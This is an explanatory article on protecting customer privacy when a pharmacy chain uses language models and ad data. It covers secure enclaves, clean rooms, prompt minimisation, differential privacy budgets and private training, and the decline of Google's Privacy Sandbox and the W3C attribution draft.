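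A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. Before sending anything, the pharmacy's software requests a signed statement from the enclave's chip identifying the program running inside. If the statement matches a version the chain has checked, the software sends the encrypted prompt and a key that only the enclave can use. The model writes the email inside the enclave and returns it encrypted. Apple uses a related design for AI requests that are too large for an iPhone to process and publishes the server software for researchers to inspect.

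An enclave can hide Dana's prompt from the cloud company and its staff, but it doesn't stop the model inside from inferring that she has diabetes or mentioning it in her email. If the approved program has a flaw, such as writing prompts to a log, the enclave won't correct it. The hardware's protection can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a dishonest operator would have.

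### Data clean rooms

A data clean room is a shared system in which two companies can analyse their combined data without giving each other their customer files. Suppose the pharmacy advertises on a social network and wants to know whether the ads led to sales in its shops. Both companies upload hashed email addresses, the pharmacy adds purchases, and the network adds a record of who saw the ads. The clean room matches the two lists and runs only approved queries, such as counting how many people who saw the ad bought sun lotion. It normally withholds results for very small groups.

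The network doesn't see Dana's purchases, and the pharmacy doesn't see which ads she viewed. But the clean room's operator, which is sometimes the advertising platform, may be able to see both. As with ad reports, the companies can also learn about one person by comparing totals for two groups that differ only by that person. Some clean rooms let companies export an audience for targeting, so a sensitive query can produce a list of people who will see an ad.

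FTC staff warned in November 2024 that clean rooms don't protect privacy automatically and that companies can use them to obscure what they do with data. The pharmacy should therefore approve a short list of questions in advance, block exports, and check who operates the clean room. If the pharmacy lets a language model write the queries, it should apply the same limits to the model.

### The pharmacy's prompt, before and after

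Here is the developer's draft again:

> Write a friendly email of no more than 80 words for a pharmacy chain. Recommend one of this week's offers and make it feel personal. The customer is Dana, born in 1968. Recent purchases: urea foot cream (twice), seamless socks, sugar-free cough sweets, reading glasses. Recent searches: "numb feet at night", "metformin upset stomach". Segments: Foot care, repeat buyer; Responds to discounts. Offers: foot cream, 20% off; vitamin D, two for one; sun lotion, half price.

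Deleting the name, year of birth, searches and foot-care label, and replacing the products with one broad category, gives this version:

> Write a friendly email of no more than 80 words for a pharmacy chain. Recommend one of this week's offers. The customer often buys personal care products and responds to discounts. Offers: foot cream, 20% off; vitamin D, two for one; sun lotion, half price.

Nothing in the new prompt points to diabetes, and thousands of members would have the same description. It is also much less useful, because "personal care" gives the model little reason to choose one offer over another. The chain can therefore remove the category too and write one email for the whole segment:

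> Write a friendly email of no more than 80 words for a pharmacy chain. The readers respond to discounts. Include all three offers, and don't mention or imply anything about the readers' health, age or past purchases. Offers: foot cream, 20% off; vitamin D, two for one; sun lotion, half price.

Before using the second version, the chain should repeat its inference audit with the old and new prompts. If a model can still predict which members have diabetes more accurately than it could from age alone, the categories are too narrow. The third version doesn't need this test because it contains no individual's data.

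An online shop with thousands of products can't list them all in every email. It could instead let software on its own computers choose a product based on Dana's history, then ask the model to write about that product without mentioning a customer. The model's provider would learn only that the shop sells foot cream. But the shop would still be using her health-related purchases, and anyone who saw the email on her phone could still learn about her condition.

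## Using differential privacy, and what it does not protect

A company that keeps its customer records to itself can still reveal them through the statistics it gives out. Suppose a sock manufacturer asks the pharmacy how many members in one town buy its diabetic socks. The pharmacy answers 12 one month and 11 the next, after Dana leaves the loyalty scheme. Anyone who sees both answers and knows that only Dana left can work out that she bought the socks. Differential privacy makes this much harder by adding random noise to each answer, so that the same answer would be almost as likely without Dana's record as with it.

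### The definition

Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025), in *CriteoPrivateAds*, give the standard definition:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is a computation that involves chance, such as a noisy count. D and D′ are any two databases that differ in one record, and S is any set of results M could produce. The number e is about 2.718. If δ (delta) is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) therefore means stronger privacy.

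Suppose an observer knows every other member's record and thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana has diabetes, or odds of 1 to 9. A published result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, the odds can reach 2.718 to 9, a probability of about 23%. If ε is 8, they can reach 2,981 to 9, a probability of 99.7%.

Delta (δ) is an allowance for rare failures, and it must be tiny. A computation that picked one of the pharmacy's 200,000 members at random and published her whole file would satisfy the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of 1 in 200,000. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

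### Noise on a count of 12

The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the error, equals the most that one record can change the answer divided by ε. One member can change the count of sock buyers by 1, so an ε of 0.5 gives a scale of 2. The chance of an error of 6 or more is e^(−6/2), or about 5%, so the manufacturer will usually receive a number between 6 and 18.

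| ε | Average error in a count | Highest an observer's 10% estimate can go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 69% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 99.7% |

Sales totals need more noise than counts, because one customer can spend a lot. The pharmacy could cap each member's contribution to the total at €100, which gives a noise scale of €200 at an ε of 0.5. Noise of that size hardly matters for weekly sales of €33,000, but it would obscure the sales of one small shop.

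Who adds the noise also matters. In the example, the pharmacy holds the true count and adds noise once. Under local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust a central collector, but the errors accumulate. If 10,000 devices each added Laplace noise with a scale of 2, the total would typically be off by about 280, compared with about 3 if a trusted collector added the noise once.

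### Protecting one record or a customer's whole history

An ε means little until the company says what counts as one record. If the pharmacy counts each basket as one record and protects it with an ε of 0.5, the formula limits what someone can learn from one basket. If Dana has 100 baskets in the data, the ε for all of them together is 100 times as high, or 50, which allows near-certain conclusions about her. User-level protection instead treats everything from one customer as a single record, which usually requires capping how much each customer contributes and adding more noise.

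Sebbar and colleagues at the ad company Criteo released records of 100 million ad displays from 30 days of its logs for researchers to test advertising systems that protect privacy. Each person gets a new ID every day, which protects them but prevents outsiders from using the data to measure how well a system protects one person's data over the whole month.

Some methods protect only part of a record. Label differential privacy protects only the outcome, such as whether a click led to a sale. *RPWithPrior* (2026) tests this on another Criteo dataset, hiding how much each person spent after clicking on a product ad. Its method predicted the amounts better than most other private methods, but it did not protect which products people clicked on. If Dana clicked on an ad for diabetic socks, hiding the price she paid would not hide that she may have diabetes. *Training Differentially Private Ad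 Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) covers an intermediate case, in which the advertiser already knows some facts about a person and the method protects the rest.

### How repeated reports use up the budget

Each new report about the same people reveals a little more about them, so the privacy losses add up. If the pharmacy publishes the sock count every week for a year with an ε of 0.5 each time, the total ε is 26. The manufacturer could exploit this simply by averaging the 52 reports. If the true count stayed at 12, the average would typically be within 0.5 of it.

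A privacy budget limits the total privacy loss. With a yearly budget of 1, the pharmacy could publish one count with an average error of 1, four counts with an average error of 4 each, or 52 weekly counts with an average error of 52 each. An error of 52 would make the weekly counts useless for a group of 12. More careful accounting can lower the total somewhat if the pharmacy accepts a small δ, but publishing more counts would still mean more error in each.

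The chain can use less of its privacy budget by planning its questions. Once it has published a noisy count, anyone can round it, graph it or compare it with last year's without further privacy loss. If every member belongs to exactly one of the twelve segments, moving Dana from one to another changes only two counts, so publishing all twelve with the same noise uses an ε of 1 instead of 6. But if each marketing team asks its own questions without telling the others, nobody knows the total ε.

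Bidding for ads can also leak information over time. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) considers an advertiser with a fixed budget and thousands of auctions. If the advertiser spends heavily to reach Dana, it has less to bid for the next visitor, so its later bids depend partly on what it knew about her. The paper's method limits how much one person's data can affect the bids other people can observe, and is designed to still win as many valuable clicks as the budget allows.

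### Private training and fine-tuning

In ordinary training, software uses each example to calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would help the model predict that example. Differentially private training first shrinks, or clips, any gradient above a set size, so that no example can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined gradients before updating the weights. A complaint about Dana's bleeding heel can't move the weights far, and the noise hides most of what remains, which limits memorisation. The model can still learn patterns that many members share, because their gradients push it in the same direction.

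In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) explain that clipping and noise make a model learn less from each example and lower its final accuracy. They train a second program to adjust the clipping and noise during training. In *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) fine-tunes only selected parts of the model, because even efficient methods such as LoRA leave a substantial gap between private and ordinary training.

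Two results suggest how much differential privacy reduces a model's performance. Da Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 87.8% of the time with an ε of 6.7 for each training example, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. In 2025 Google trained a small model called VaultGemma from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. It performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Neither privacy guarantee covers everything one person wrote, and neither result involves advertising.

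Ad data is harder to protect in some ways. Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* that clicks and purchases are rare, and that each example affects only a few of the model's weights. Private training adds noise to all the weights, including those for products that nobody in the current batch bought. They still conclude that private training can produce useful predictions of clicks, conversion rates and the number of conversions.

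In the pharmacy's illustrative estimate, using individual records instead of segments increased purchases by only 2%. That gain could disappear if private training made the model even slightly worse at choosing products. The chain would also have to group Dana's 100 or so near-identical training examples and clip them together, or the privacy guarantee would apply only to each email separately, not to her data as a whole.

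### Synthetic customer data

A company can also train a program to generate records of fictional customers who resemble its real ones, then give those records to its marketing team or a model provider. If the training used differential privacy, the company can generate as many records as it likes without using more of the privacy budget. The team could use them to test prompts or try out new segments.

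Synthetic records aren't automatically private, because a generator can memorise a real shopping basket and reproduce it under a made-up name. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Theresa Stadler and colleagues (2022) attacked several kinds of synthetic data and found that people with unusual records often remained exposed. Differential privacy gave better protection but made the data less useful, and it was hard to predict which features of the original would survive. Noise tends to erase rare patterns first, so a synthetic dataset might reproduce the winter demand for vitamin D but lose the 12 sock buyers.

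Synthetic data seems more promising for teaching a search system what people generally ask. In *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems using Differentially Private Language Models*, Aldo Carranza and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on real search queries with differential privacy, then used it to write synthetic queries. A search system trained on the synthetic queries found relevant results much better than one trained with differential privacy directly on the real queries. The privacy guarantee covered one query at a time, so Dana would have less protection if she had searched about her feet 30 times.

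### A private model can still infer that Dana has diabetes

Suppose the pharmacy trains a model on its members' baskets with perfect differential privacy. The model learns that people who buy urea foot cream and seamless socks are more likely to have diabetes. It would learn this even without Dana's record, because thousands of other members show the same pattern. An employee then puts Dana's basket into a prompt, and the model replies that she probably has diabetes.

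The guarantee still holds, because it covers only what Dana contributed to the training data, not what someone can infer by running the model on her basket later. She would be just as exposed if she had joined the loyalty scheme after the model was trained.

Differential privacy deliberately allows findings that reveal something about people who were not in the study, because a method that prevented them would prevent most research. Statisticians often give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer, from which an insurer can learn something about every smoker, including those who refused to take part. Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of Private Advertising*, accept this but argue that custom audiences make the problem worse. They compare a custom audience to a science-fiction book club whose members have an unusually high rate of cancer. The finding applies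 to the club's members rather than to science-fiction readers in general, and the advertiser has the members' names.

Ordinary market research can produce such findings. In an example from Hogan and colleagues, a meal-kit company shows the same audience two ads, one with a toddler and one without. If the toddler ad sells more, the company learns that many people in the audience probably have young children. It can then use further ads to test other traits, such as whether those parents prefer healthy meals. Hogan and colleagues prove that any advertising system useful enough for this kind of research must reveal something about its audience, even if its reports are differentially private. The advertiser can learn the same thing despite the added noise, but needs a larger campaign to do so.

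One proposal is to decide which traits are sensitive and limit what reports can reveal about those traits in the group as a whole. A report about meal kits might then need less protection than one about diabetic socks. This seems right for the pharmacy, because its noisy reports could otherwise confirm that a list of named customers responds unusually well to diabetes ads.

Adding noise to the prompt or to the choice of product can protect Dana's basket from inference. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this idea to the text a user sends. But a privacy limit set for each character gives much weaker protection to a whole word. If each letter has an ε of 1, the nine letters of "metformin" could have a total ε of 9.

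*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) lists adding noise to the finished list of recommendations as an alternative to adding it to the training data or during training. With three offers and an ε of 1, the pharmacy's software would send Dana the best offer 58% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time. Her husband could learn little from one email about foot cream. Over twelve weeks, though, the ε would rise to 12, and he would probably notice which offer came most often. The chain's existing plan to send everyone all three offers avoids this.

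### What happened to Google's Privacy Sandbox

The largest attempt to use differential privacy in advertising was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser tools announced in 2019 to replace the third-party cookies that ad companies used to follow people between websites. Topics gave advertisers a person's broad interests. Protected Audience ran an auction in the browser to select ads related to sites the person had visited. Attribution Reporting linked sales to ads through reports that were limited in detail and had noise added.

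Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies in 2024, so advertisers had little reason to change. On 17 October 2025, Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* announced that the company would retire most of the tools, citing low adoption. The UK's competition regulator released Google from its commitments on the project the same day, AdExchanger reported.

For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week, starting in June 2025. Use of Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, well before the announcement. Of 265 companies enrolled to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any Sandbox tool in the first week of the study. About 70% of sites still had ordinary third-party cookies after visitors accepted cookies in Chrome.

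Removing the tools has taken longer than planned. In a June 2026 update to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Xiao (2025) reported that use of Topics had fallen from about 13% of page loads to 4.9%. But Lin (2025), in a similar notice with the same title, put Attribution Reporting at 19.7%, almost unchanged since November, because a few ad companies' scripts appear on many pages. Google's *Chrome 153* (2026), the notes for a version released on 8 September, lists Attribution Reporting and Protected Audience among its deprecations and removals.

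### Private ad measurement in 2026

Browser makers are now working on a shared replacement for measuring ads. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published its latest draft in September as *Attribution Level 1* (2026). Suppose Dana sees a pharmacy ad on a news site and later buys sun lotion from the pharmacy's website:

1. The news site asks her browser to save a note that it showed the ad.
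2. When she buys something, the pharmacy's site asks the browser for a report.
3. The browser looks for a matching ad, deducts the cost from a weekly privacy budget for that shop, and returns an encrypted report. The shop gets a valid report whether or not there was a match, so it learns nothing from receiving one.
4. An aggregation service that the browser trusts combines the reports, adds noise to the totals and sends them to the shop.

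Once the privacy budget runs out, the browser returns empty reports, which look to the shop the same as reports containing data. *Big Bird* (2025) describes how the browser enforces the budget on the person's device.

The draft acknowledges limits to this guarantee. It covers one browser, one shop and one week, so Dana gets separate budgets for her phone and laptop, and new ones every week. Companies that recognise her on several sites, for example by her email address, could combine what each site learns. The analysis behind the weekly budgets also assumes that one site's results don't affect what another site later records. W3C concedes that this can't hold in practice, because advertisers change their ads in response to results. An overall budget for all sites avoids that assumption, but it has to be so large that it offers no meaningful protection by itself.

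The system isn't ready for a pharmacy to rely on. Chrome's developers announced a prototype in *Intent to Prototype* without giving a release date. Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* explains that an earlier experiment in Firefox never went live and that Mozilla later removed it. Apple introduced a more limited tool, Private Click Measurement, in Safari in 2021. It restricts how much data a report can hold and delays sending the report, but doesn't add noise.

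The ad industry is divided over the draft. In Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*, James Rosewell of the pressure group Movement for an Open Web argues that the draft could give browser makers too much influence over measurement. Aram Zucker-Scharff, who co-chairs the W3C group, replies that the work began before Privacy Sandbox and takes place in public. Rosewell's concern deserves an answer even if the process is open, because a company that makes a browser may also sell ads and have its own data on whether those ads work.

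### Does noise harm small advertisers?

The same amount of noise matters more to a small business. An error of 6 could halve a count of 12 but would make no practical difference to a count of 12,000. A large platform can also see exact sales on its own site, while a small shop that advertises elsewhere has to rely on noisy reports.

Small counts are unreliable even without added noise. If a shop sells 12 pairs of socks in an average week, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 3.5. Privacy noise with an ε of 0.5 raises that to about 4.5. For the pharmacy's 2,200 weekly purchases from segment emails, chance typically moves the total by about 47, and the added noise makes almost no difference.

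A small shop can also count buyers over four weeks instead of one. If 48 different people buy, the count is four times as large as a weekly count of 12, but the noise is the same. The later results are a disadvantage if the shop has to decide next week whether to keep paying for an ad. But exempting small groups from the noise would leave the most exposed customers unprotected, because one person's data is easiest to pick out in a small group.

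### Do large epsilons protect anyone?

Protected Audience shows how a company could truthfully advertise differential privacy while offering very little of it. The tool summarised a person's activity on a website as one of 4,096 possible values and sometimes replaced the true value with a random one. Sebbar and colleagues calculate that its ε was about 12.9, which means the reported value was wrong only 1% of the time. In the worst case, an observer who was 10% confident in a guess about the person could become 99.998% confident after seeing the reported value.

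Defenders of large epsilons reply that the formula describes the worst case, in which the observer knows everyone else's data, and that real attacks are much less successful. Experiments in model training provide good evidence for this. When Carlini and colleagues planted fake records in training data in 2019, adding even very small amounts of noise during training left almost no measurable trace of them, although the epsilons were too large to guarantee anything. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) also found that training with a fairly large epsilon could substantially reduce leaks from language models.

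That evidence supports using private training even when a small ε would ruin the model. It doesn't apply to Protected Audience, where anyone who received the value could read it and be right 99% of the time. It also can't rule out a better attack next year, and that possibility is the main reason to want a mathematical guarantee. If a supplier offers the pharmacy a model with an ε of 8, the chain should ask whether that covers one basket or a customer's whole history, and for how long. It should then run its own tests with fake members.
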